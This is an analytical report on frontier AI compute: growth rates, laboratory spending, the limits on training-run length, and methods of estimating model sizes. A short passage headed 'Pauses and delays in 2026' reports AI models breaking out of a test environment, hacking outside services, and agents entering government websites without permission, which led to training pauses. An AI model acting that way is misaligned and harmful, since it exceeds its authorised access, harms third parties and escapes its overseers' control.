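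The largest known data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI and now part of SpaceX. If the whole site trained one model for 100 days with 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, it would perform about 10²⁸ FLOP, twenty times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. The hardware for a run of that size therefore exists, but no such run is publicly known. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so much of the capacity for 2028 must already be under construction.

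The supply of chips grows 2.5 times a year, which is not enough on its own to sustain fivefold annual growth in training compute. Making training runs about 1.4 times longer each year raises the possible growth to 3.5 times a year. If the fivefold trend has continued since 2024, the remaining factor of 1.4 must come from the largest runs using a growing share of the world's chips, or from better use of each chip, for instance through shorter number formats.

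### What the laboratories spend

Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The prospectus for its share sale supports the estimate, as compute and infrastructure costs in the second quarter of 2026 were four times as high as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. The evidence for OpenAI is less direct. Press reports put its cloud bill at $16.3 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives a commitment of about $50 billion for 2026.

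OpenAI's cloud bill rose 2.4-fold in 2025, but its computing capacity rose about 4.5-fold between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The capacity estimates are based on OpenAI's figures for the electric power of the data centres it used: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch assumes that each year's new power went to the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. It divides that power by what each type of chip draws, about 1,450 watts for an H100 including its share of the surrounding equipment, and adds up the resulting capacity. A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending and typical rental prices gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the power-based estimate of 1.74 million.

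| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | power disclosed by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million) | estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million) | power estimated by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64 million) | estimated share of Meta's chips |
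| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | known data centres |

The ranges for the first four are 90% intervals. Anthropic's figure depends on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's total. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill that year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference, but OpenAI's estimate of a competitor may also be biased. For DeepMind and Meta, the main uncertainty is how much of the parent company's capacity goes to advertising, recommendations and cloud customers.

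### Why a laboratory's compute is not its training run

Laboratories use the same chips for experiments, final training runs and serving customers. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Its prospectus is the best recent evidence of how a frontier laboratory divides its compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at most 27% of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, and the rest went to free access. A year earlier, the share for paying customers was up to 44%. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 compute budget on research and development.

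Final training runs account for a small part of research compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of each company's research compute spending went to training the models it released. The figure was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024 and, over roughly the following year, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest paid for smaller experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

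MiniMax's figure is the least certain. About 40% of its estimated training cost comes from Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%. All three percentages are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

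OpenAI's final training runs cost about $500 million in 2024, or 7% of its $6.8 billion cloud bill. Nobody outside Anthropic knows its equivalent figure. If final runs took 10% of Anthropic's research spending, they cost about $600 million in the first half of 2026. That amount would buy about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for all its models together, assuming $2 per H100-hour, 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% utilisation. This estimate is consistent with Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. A company can therefore spend billions of dollars on compute while training fairly small models.

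Serving customers also competes with research for chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, yet it gave customers a smaller share of that compute in 2026 than in 2025. It evidently set aside compute for research rather than using only what customers left over.

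### The nine-month limit on training runs

Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute, and they will probably stop adding to it before the other sources do. A developer that wants the best model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, but it must then use older chips and algorithms. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. Waiting a year therefore makes the same budget 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 times as effective.

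In a simple version of this model, a run of L years that ends on a fixed date is worth

L × 4.05^(−L)

The first factor is the benefit of training for longer, and the second is the disadvantage of starting with older technology. Their product is highest at L = 1/ln 4.05 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch's central estimate (90% interval: 6.1 to 14.2 months). Epoch finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020 and would reach this limit around May 2027, though the date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029.

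In the simple model, extending a training run from 6 months to the limit of 8.6 adds 43% to its FLOP but makes it only about 6% more valuable, so developers have little reason to extend it that far. Faster progress in algorithms also shortens the optimal run. If algorithms became 6 times as efficient each year, the upper end of Epoch's range, the optimal length would fall to 5.7 months. However, developers can add new chips to a run that is already under way, so they have less reason to wait for them before starting.

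If run length stops growing and everything else continues, the 5× trend falls to 5/1.4 = 3.6 times a year. Suppose the largest run uses 10²⁷ FLOP when that happens:

| What continues to grow | Growth a year | Doubling time | Largest run three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, as on the 5× trend | 5× | 5.2 months | 1.25 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Everything except run length | 3.6× | 6.5 months | 4.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
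| Only the world's supply of chips | 2.5× | 9 months | 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

In the second case, the largest run uses 2.7 times less compute than it would have on the 5× trend. Even Epoch's "Confident" compute estimates may be off by a factor of 3, so a slowdown of this size might take years to show clearly in the data. Developers could prevent the slowdown by building clusters faster or spreading a run over more of them. With chip speed growing by a factor of 1.41 a year, keeping to the 5× trend would require the number of chips in the largest run to grow by a factor of about 3.5 a year instead of 2.5.

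### The share of the world's chips, and the money to buy more

The last row of the table describes what would happen if the largest runs also stopped taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI capacity operating at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped laboratories together used less than half. The leaders therefore still had room to grow faster than the industry. If two companies with a combined 20% share quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

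After that, the leading laboratories' compute can grow only about as fast as the world's total. To keep that total growing fourfold each year, buyers would have to increase their spending about 2.7 times a year, even if chip performance per dollar keeps improving at the current 49% a year. Epoch expects AI capital spending of about $1 trillion in 2027, so 2029 would require about $7 trillion, around 6% of world output today. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Progress would continue even if spending stayed constant, because buyers would still add chips every year and newer chips do more per dollar.

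Epoch AI's longer-range forecasts do not fully agree. The *2024 Impact Report* found it quite likely that compute scaling could continue until 2030, making training runs 10,000 times larger, and the November 2026 dashboard still describes current trends as set to continue that long. The May 2026 article on the laboratories' share calls the growth unsustainable unless the world changes fundamentally. The May article is more persuasive about the years just before 2030, because it accounts for how much spending has already grown and how much of the world's chip supply the leading companies may soon use. A single laboratory could still train one exceptionally large model by devoting a larger share of its chips to that model.

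Spending is still increasing. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) projected that capital spending by the largest cloud companies would reach nearly $700 billion in 2026, still not enough to meet demand. Epoch AI recorded $156 billion in the first quarter, up from $141 billion in the previous quarter.

Borrowing has so far let companies build computing capacity that they could not pay for from their own profits. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion of this debt to a separate company that buys TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom promised to cover losses on $30 billion of that amount. The largest portion with Broadcom's support pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without it pays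 8.5%. Investors bought the riskier debt too, and Epoch concluded in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute.

That conclusion depends on one fast-growing company and on suppliers willing to guarantee its payments. Anthropic's later commitments are far larger. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five biggest compute deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year, more than twice its annualised revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Estimates of all its commitments range from about $520 billion to $807 billion, because the prospectus leaves the total blank and analysts count leases and optional purchases differently. Anthropic must pay about 80% of the lowest estimate whether or not it uses the capacity, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. If revenue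 stopped growing, lenders would have reason to finance much less.

### Power and memory

Spending more money does not quickly get a data centre connected to the grid. Anthropic's prospectus lists delays in connecting data centres to power and shortages of chips and equipment among its risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. Permits, lawsuits and supply chain disruptions can cause such delays. In June 2026, the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users such as data centres. Anthropic and its partners spread one building programme over five sites and several developers, partly because sites that already have power and permits are scarce.

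Memory limits both how many AI chips manufacturers can make and how much work each chip can do. An AI chip needs fast memory beside it to hold the model's parameters, and when a model generates text one token at a time, the chip often spends more time fetching numbers from memory than calculating with them. Counts of H100-equivalents leave this out because they compare only peak calculating speed. Epoch AI's newer index also includes memory and the connections between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Recent chips have therefore improved more than their FLOP figures suggest for inference and reinforcement learning, because both involve generating a lot of text.

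### Pauses and delays in 2026

In 2026, laboratories also began to hold back training for safety reasons. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller runs continued.

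OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models in September, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission, according to Beaumont (2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI later said this pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work, many from its pretraining and reinforcement learning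 teams.

These interruptions have a small effect compared with the uncertainty in the compute figures. At fivefold growth a year, compute grows by a factor of 1.2 in six weeks, and the chips can still do other work during an interruption. New safeguards may have a more lasting effect. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored, which includes all reinforcement learning with tools on its more capable models.

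## What technical reports disclose about model size

The file size of an open-weight model gives a quick check on the parameter count its developer announces. Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo in December 2026, and the 16-bit version takes up 2.22 terabytes, according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*. Each 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, so the files hold about 1.11 trillion parameters, which agrees with the 1.1 trillion Amazon announced.

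Lists of closed models' sizes often mix disclosed figures with executives' remarks and outside estimates. Thompson (2026), who maintains a table of more than 800 models, prints his own estimates in italics and disclosed figures in regular type, a distinction that is lost when the numbers are copied without formatting. His italicized "2T" means roughly 1 to 3 trillion, or up to 4 trillion on a looser standard.

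### From GPT-1 to GPT-4

OpenAI disclosed the sizes of its first three GPT models. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019 and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, a 1,500-fold increase in two years. OpenAI left the model's size out of the GPT-4 technical report in March 2023, citing competition and safety. It has since published the sizes of its open-weight models. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active.

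GPT-4 is usually said to have about 1.8 trillion parameters, an estimate from leaked information that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in 2023. According to the leak, the model is a mixture of experts with about 280 billion active parameters and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule then gives a training compute of 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the usual estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵. This agreement is only weak evidence for either figure, since both depend on second-hand reports.

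### The smaller models of 2023 and 2024

If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, model size grew tenfold in the 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. At the same rate, the largest models would have reached about 8 trillion parameters by December 2024, but they shrank instead. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

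His strongest evidence came from open-weight models. The best two at the end of 2024 were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both scored higher than the original GPT-4 on an index that combines many benchmarks, so a model no longer needed a trillion parameters to reach that level.

Erdil estimated the size of closed models from their speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. Its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil used an Epoch AI model of inference costs to estimate how fast and cheaply Nvidia H200 chips could serve scaled-down versions of GPT-4. GPT-4o's speed and price matched a version about one eighth of GPT-4's size, though he said the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.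 Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower than GPT-4o, at about 60 tokens per second, and cost $15, so he guessed that it was larger.

This method assumes that the newer models were built like GPT-4. A model with the same number of active parameters but many more experts could have a far larger total and still run about as fast, given enough chips. Kimi K3, an open-weight model of 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, also costs $15 per million output tokens, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Later estimates based on factual knowledge put GPT-4o well above 200 billion parameters. Erdil's evidence therefore supports a fall in computation per token more strongly than a fall in total parameters.

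Erdil gave four causes, the first of which was demand. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, developers had far more users than they had planned for, which made it worthwhile to train smaller models for longer. Meta released 70-billion-parameter versions of both Llama 2 and Llama 3, but trained the Llama 3 version on about 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. Developers also used distillation to give small models some of the ability of large ones, and Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had both likely been distilled from larger models.

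The second cause was the switch from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's, which calls for smaller models and more data for the same compute. The third was reasoning, because speed matters much more when a model writes ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees, and smaller models are faster. Finally, laboratories had begun to generate training data with other models, which lets them spend more compute on each training token without enlarging the trained model.

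Erdil expected the decline to end, because the change of scaling law could happen only once and because larger models make better use of a big inference budget. He gave an 80% probability that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the model sizes needed to check this forecast, but open-weight models did grow again, in a way that kept the cost per token low.

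### The return to a trillion parameters

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Seven months later, Moonshot AI released *Kimi K2* (2025), which has a trillion parameters. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), Moonshot used 384 experts, up from DeepSeek-V3's 256, because more experts lowered the loss for the same compute in its tests. It also halved the number of attention heads, the units that compare tokens with one another, from 128 to 64. Keeping 128 heads would have lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2% but increased inference compute by 83% on an input of 128,000 tokens.

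Kimi K2 therefore has 55% more parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but 12% fewer active ones. Baidu announced ERNIE 5.0 in November 2025 with about 2.4 trillion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and 49 billion active, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 284 billion and 13 billion active. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters and 104 billion active. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) reports that the largest Chinese models until then were DeepSeek-V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, with 1.6 trillion parameters each. Baidu's figure for ERNIE 5.0 is higher, so this can be true only of open-weight models.

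The large open-weight models that followed were smaller than Kimi K3. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active, according to NVIDIA. The Next Web reported that the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026. Amazon's Ergo followed in December.

### How DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 carry their size

Most of the parameters in these models are in the experts, as the dimensions on Kimi K3's model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, make clear. Of its 93 layers, 92 contain experts, and each of those has 896. Before a token's representation enters an expert, the layer compresses it from 7,168 numbers to 3,584. An expert of this type has three matrices of 3,584 × 3,072 parameters, or about 33 million in all. The total is then

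33 million × 896 × 92 ≈ 2.72 trillion

which is about 98% of the model. The compression halves the size of each expert, so the same memory holds twice as many of them.

The router picks 16 of the 896 experts for each token, or less than 2%. In the whole model, 3.7% of parameters are active, because every token also passes through attention, two experts that are always on and a few smaller parts. The 16 chosen experts account for about 49 billion of the 104 billion active parameters.

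Running so many experts made training harder because the router may overuse some and leave others idle. Developers of most earlier models corrected this in small steps that they had to tune. According to *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI instead calculated each expert's adjustment directly from the distribution of the router's scores. The company reports that the new architecture, better data and better training methods together made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as with Kimi K2. If that holds for training compute, Kimi K3 needs about 40% as much compute as Kimi K2 to reach a given quality. The 2.5 figure is Moonshot's own and does not separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data.

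Storing each parameter in fewer bits has made the memory requirements manageable. At 16 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would need 5.6 terabytes of memory, about as much as 70 H100 chips have. Moonshot trained it from the fine-tuning stage onwards to work with 4-bit parameters, which cuts the memory needed to roughly 1.4 terabytes. DeepSeek also stores the experts of DeepSeek-V4 as 4-bit parameters.

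Both companies also reduced the computation that attention requires. Most language models store a record of every earlier token for attention to use. DeepSeek-V4 merges the records of neighbouring tokens into single entries. Some layers use only a selection of these entries, while others compress the records much more heavily and use every entry. With a million tokens of input, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed, although it has more active parameters. Kimi K3 replaces the growing record with a fixed-size summary in 69 of its 93 layers.

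The two companies used these savings differently. DeepSeek kept the number of active parameters low, while Moonshot more than tripled it between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* summarises Moonshot's reasoning. Developers of open models had put most of their effort into reinforcement learning and inference, while their pretrained models had stayed near a trillion parameters. Moonshot argued that if everyone refined base models of the same size, open models would end up much alike and fall further behind the best closed ones. Kimi K3's results are compatible with this argument but can't prove it, since Moonshot changed the architecture and data as well as the size. By Moonshot's own account, the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

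### Elon Musk's figures for Grok

The largest sizes any company has stated for its recent models come from a conversation between Elon Musk and the investor Ron Baron at Baron's conference on 14 November 2025. Musk said that Grok 5 is "a 6 trillion parameter model" and that Grok 3 and Grok 4 are based on a model with 3 trillion (The Singju Post, *Fireside Chat Elon Musk at Ron Baron's 32nd Baron Investment Conference Transcript*). He also said that Grok 5 would have more intelligence per gigabyte than Grok 4 and would learn from pictures, video and audio as well as text.

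Musk ran the company that made the models, so he was in a position to know their size. But he was speaking to investors and gave no active parameter count or number of training tokens. The last Grok model in the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a list of open-weight models, is Grok-1, which has 314 billion parameters, 79 billion of them active. Outsiders could count its parameters in its files. If Musk's figure is right, xAI's models grew about tenfold in the year between the release of Grok-1's weights and the launch of Grok 3.

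Thompson had estimated 3 trillion parameters for both Grok 3 and Grok 4 before Musk spoke, and he treats the agreement as support for his method. The two models share a base, so this counts as only one correct estimate. He also says Erdil's estimate of 200 billion matches his own for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, but Erdil was writing about GPT-4o.

Musk expected to release Grok 5, which has 6 trillion parameters, in the first quarter of 2026. He was still describing it as a future model in November, according to the International Business Times UK, so outsiders have not been able to use it.

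Larger models may follow. Reuters reported in July that MiniMax was developing a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, which could appear as early as the third quarter of 2026. In September, Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design arm, predicted that six or seven Chinese laboratories would aim for models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years, according to Live Science's *Huawei unveils 'SuperCluster' architecture*. Huawei has a commercial interest in this forecast because it sells the computers such models would need. Some closed models may already be larger than Kimi K3, but this has only been inferred from their answers.

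### Why parameter counts mislead

Ranking the models by active parameters times training tokens gives a very different order from ranking them by total size. The compute column in the table below uses the 6ND rule unless otherwise noted. Where the token count is missing, the column gives compute per trillion training tokens.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters (share) | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Kind of figure |
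|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion (100%) | 0.3 trillion | 3.15 × 10²³ | disclosed |
| M6-10T (2021) | 10 trillion | – | – | about 2 × 10²², from hardware | size disclosed, compute estimated |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 1.8 trillion | 280 billion (16%) | 13 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | rumoured |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion (100%) | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | disclosed |
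| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion (5.5%) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | disclosed |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 (2025) | 3 trillion | – | – | – | stated by Musk |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion (3.1%) | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | disclosed |
| Kimi K2.6 (2026) | 1 trillion | 32 billion (3.2%) | 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | tokens as listed by Thompson |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion (4.6%) | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | disclosed |
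| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion (3.1%) | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | disclosed |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.78 trillion | 104.2 billion (3.7%) | – | 6.3 × 10²³ per trillion tokens | size disclosed |
| Qwen3.8-Max (2026) | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion (4.0%) | – | 5.7 × 10²³ per trillion tokens | size disclosed |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-4 have similar total parameter counts, if the rumours about GPT-4 are correct. DeepSeek trained its model on 2.5 times as many tokens, but each token used less than a fifth as many parameters, so pretraining took less than half of GPT-4's compute. Llama 3.1 405B, the smallest of the three by total size, took the most compute, nearly four times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its compute also cost more than GPT-4's, at about $170 million compared with about $79 million, according to Stanford AI Index estimates cited in *The Reaction of Financial Markets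 to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it would have used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the estimate for GPT-4, a model more than three years older. Matching the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B would have taken about 60 trillion tokens.

These figures leave out post-training, which was substantial for the models of 2026 but does not change a model's parameter count. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one. xAI said it had improved Grok 4 through post-training rather than a new pretraining run.

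Alibaba's M6-10T is an extreme example. In October 2021, Alibaba announced that it had trained this ten-trillion-parameter model on 512 GPUs in about ten days. If they were Nvidia V100 chips, the standard type at the time, running at 30% of their peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, the training compute was

512 × 864,000 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOP

M6-10T was trained with about one nineteenth of the compute used for GPT-3, though it has 57 times as many parameters. Even at full speed, the chips could have supplied only 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. Alibaba saved compute partly by having the layers share one set of parameters at first, then giving each layer its own copy and continuing the training, so much of the final parameter count began as duplicates. M6-10T showed that a team could fit a huge model onto a modest cluster, but it was not a larger training effort than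 GPT-3.

The total parameter count still helps indicate how much knowledge a model can store. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the Flash version, when given extra time to reason, came close to the Pro version on reasoning tasks but remained behind on tests of knowledge. DeepSeek attributes the knowledge gap to Flash's smaller size. Flash also trailed on the hardest agent tasks.

Better training can partly make up for smaller size. In DeepSeek's tests, the pretrained DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat the pretrained DeepSeek-V3.2, which has the same 671 billion parameters as DeepSeek-V3, on most benchmarks. By the 6ND rule, V4-Flash's pretraining also took less compute than DeepSeek-V3's. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) came five months after the V4 models and has far fewer active parameters than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Before post-training, it matched V4-Pro's knowledge and predicted every held-out test set better.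 DeepSeek credits more varied data, including images, for part of the gain. DeepSeek ran all these comparisons on its own models under the same conditions, which makes them fairer than comparisons across companies, although outsiders have not seen the held-out test sets.

### Has growth in size stopped?

*Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026), a press release from the research firm Omdia, reports that the parameter counts of frontier models grew more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021 but have grown only about 5% a year since. It doesn't name the model it measures growth from, and the result depends almost entirely on that choice.

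In October 2021, Microsoft and Nvidia announced MT-NLG, a dense model with 530 billion parameters. Between MT-NLG and Kimi K3, released in July 2026, the largest disclosed size grew by about 42% a year. Google's Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model from January 2021, already had 1.6 trillion parameters, and growth from that model to Kimi K3 is 11% a year. Measured from M6-10T to Kimi K3, size fell by nearly a quarter each year.

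Omdia published its figure in May 2026, two months before Kimi K3 came out. Measured from the Switch Transformer, growth up to then was zero if the end point is DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about 8% a year if it is ERNIE 5.0. Omdia's 5% is between these rates, so the firm may have started from a sparse model about the size of the Switch Transformer. If so, its finding is correct for the largest total parameter counts, but it leaves out the fall and recovery seen in Erdil's work and the later open models. It also compares early experiments, which few people used, with commercial products.

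Active parameters have declined outright: MT-NLG used five times as many for each token as Kimi K3 does.

Omdia links the slowdown to AI agents, which rely partly on software tools and so need less from the model itself. Agents may have contributed recently, but they can't explain why models shrank in 2023 and 2024, before agents were widely used. Inference costs and the Chinchilla result better explain that decline. Training compute kept growing quickly even as growth in model size slowed. The compute of the largest known training runs grew fivefold a year, or about 3,100-fold over five years, while parameter counts growing at 5% a year would have increased 1.3-fold.

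## Inferring the size of closed models

Outsiders cannot count a closed model's parameters, so they have estimated its size either from its price and speed or from how well it answers questions about obscure facts. Price and speed mainly reflect the computation and memory traffic needed to generate each token, while knowledge of obscure facts depends more on the total number of parameters. The two methods can therefore give different answers for the same model without either being wrong.

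### Price and speed

To generate a token, chips must read the model's parameters from memory and carry out about two operations with each active parameter. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, built a mathematical model of this process that also covers the network between chips and its delays. For a given AI model and type of chip, it finds the lowest cost per token at each speed by searching over ways of splitting the work and over batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The size of a closed model can then be estimated by working backwards from its observed price and speed to a size that would make them possible. Erdil estimated this way that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters.

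It is hard to infer a model's size from its price or speed, partly because outsiders don't know the batch size. In a large batch, the chips read each parameter once and use it for many requests, which lowers the cost per token but slows the service for each user. Some companies sell a "fast mode" that runs the same model about 2.5 times as fast for 6 times the price. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Reiner Pope, explains this mainly by smaller batches. The fast version would seem to be a much larger model if judged by its price, but a smaller one if judged by its speed.

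Profit margins are also unknown. If serving a model costs its developer between 10% and 50% of the price, a given price is consistent with a fivefold range of costs. Thompson therefore treats price as only one of several clues.

A model's output speed sets an upper limit on its size, but recent hardware has made that limit very loose. Kimi K3 sends each token to 16 of 896 experts. If the router spreads its choices evenly, a batch of 256 tokens uses about 99% of the experts in a layer, so the chips have to read nearly the whole model at every step. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory and can read 576 terabytes per second. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 5 terabytes. The rack could read it in 8.7 milliseconds (5/576 of a second), which allows up to 115 tokens per second for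 each user. Real systems are slower, but a service that runs at 50 tokens per second could still be running a model of that size.

### A test of obscure knowledge

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li, chief scientist of the AI assistant company Pine AI, tried to avoid these uncertainties by testing what models know. A model can't work out the year a small town was founded the way it can work out a sum, so to know the year, it must have stored it during training. Earlier experiments found that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A founding year takes about 9 bits, because there are roughly 500 plausible years. A model that knows more such facts therefore needs more parameters. Li tested models on a sample of facts and compared closed models with open-weight models of known size.

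The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from common knowledge to extremely obscure facts. A question in the first tier asks for the capital of Norway, one in the third for the year of the Battle of Hastings, and one in the seventh for the country that contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill. GPT-5 wrote 401, mostly easy ones. Li drew 557 from the public database Wikidata, and 345 ask for a computer scientist's field along with one paper, system, institution or co-author. The remaining 97 were added manually or in other ways.

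Li defined the tiers using six "landmark" models, from a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li put a question in a tier if that tier's landmark answered it correctly and the next weaker landmark did not. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six could answer.

A correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. For the questions about researchers, naming the right field without any supporting detail earns half a point. Another AI model judges the answers. Each tier's score is the average over its questions, and the overall score is the average of the seven tier scores.

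### From a score to a parameter count

Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 89 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.147 × log₁₀ N + 0.132

Here A is the overall score and N the total number of parameters in billions. A model with ten times as many parameters scores 14.7 percentage points higher on average, and the line accounts for 91.7% of the variation in scores. Solving for N gives the estimate for a closed model:

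N = 10^((A − 0.132)/0.147)

GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%. The exponent is (0.719 − 0.132)/0.147 = 3.99, so N is about 9,800 billion, or 9.8 trillion. Li's published figure of 9.7 trillion differs slightly because these coefficients are rounded. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0%, which gives 5.3 trillion. Each additional point raises the estimate by 17%, so GPT-5.5's lead of 3.9 points makes its estimated size almost twice that of Claude Opus 4.6.

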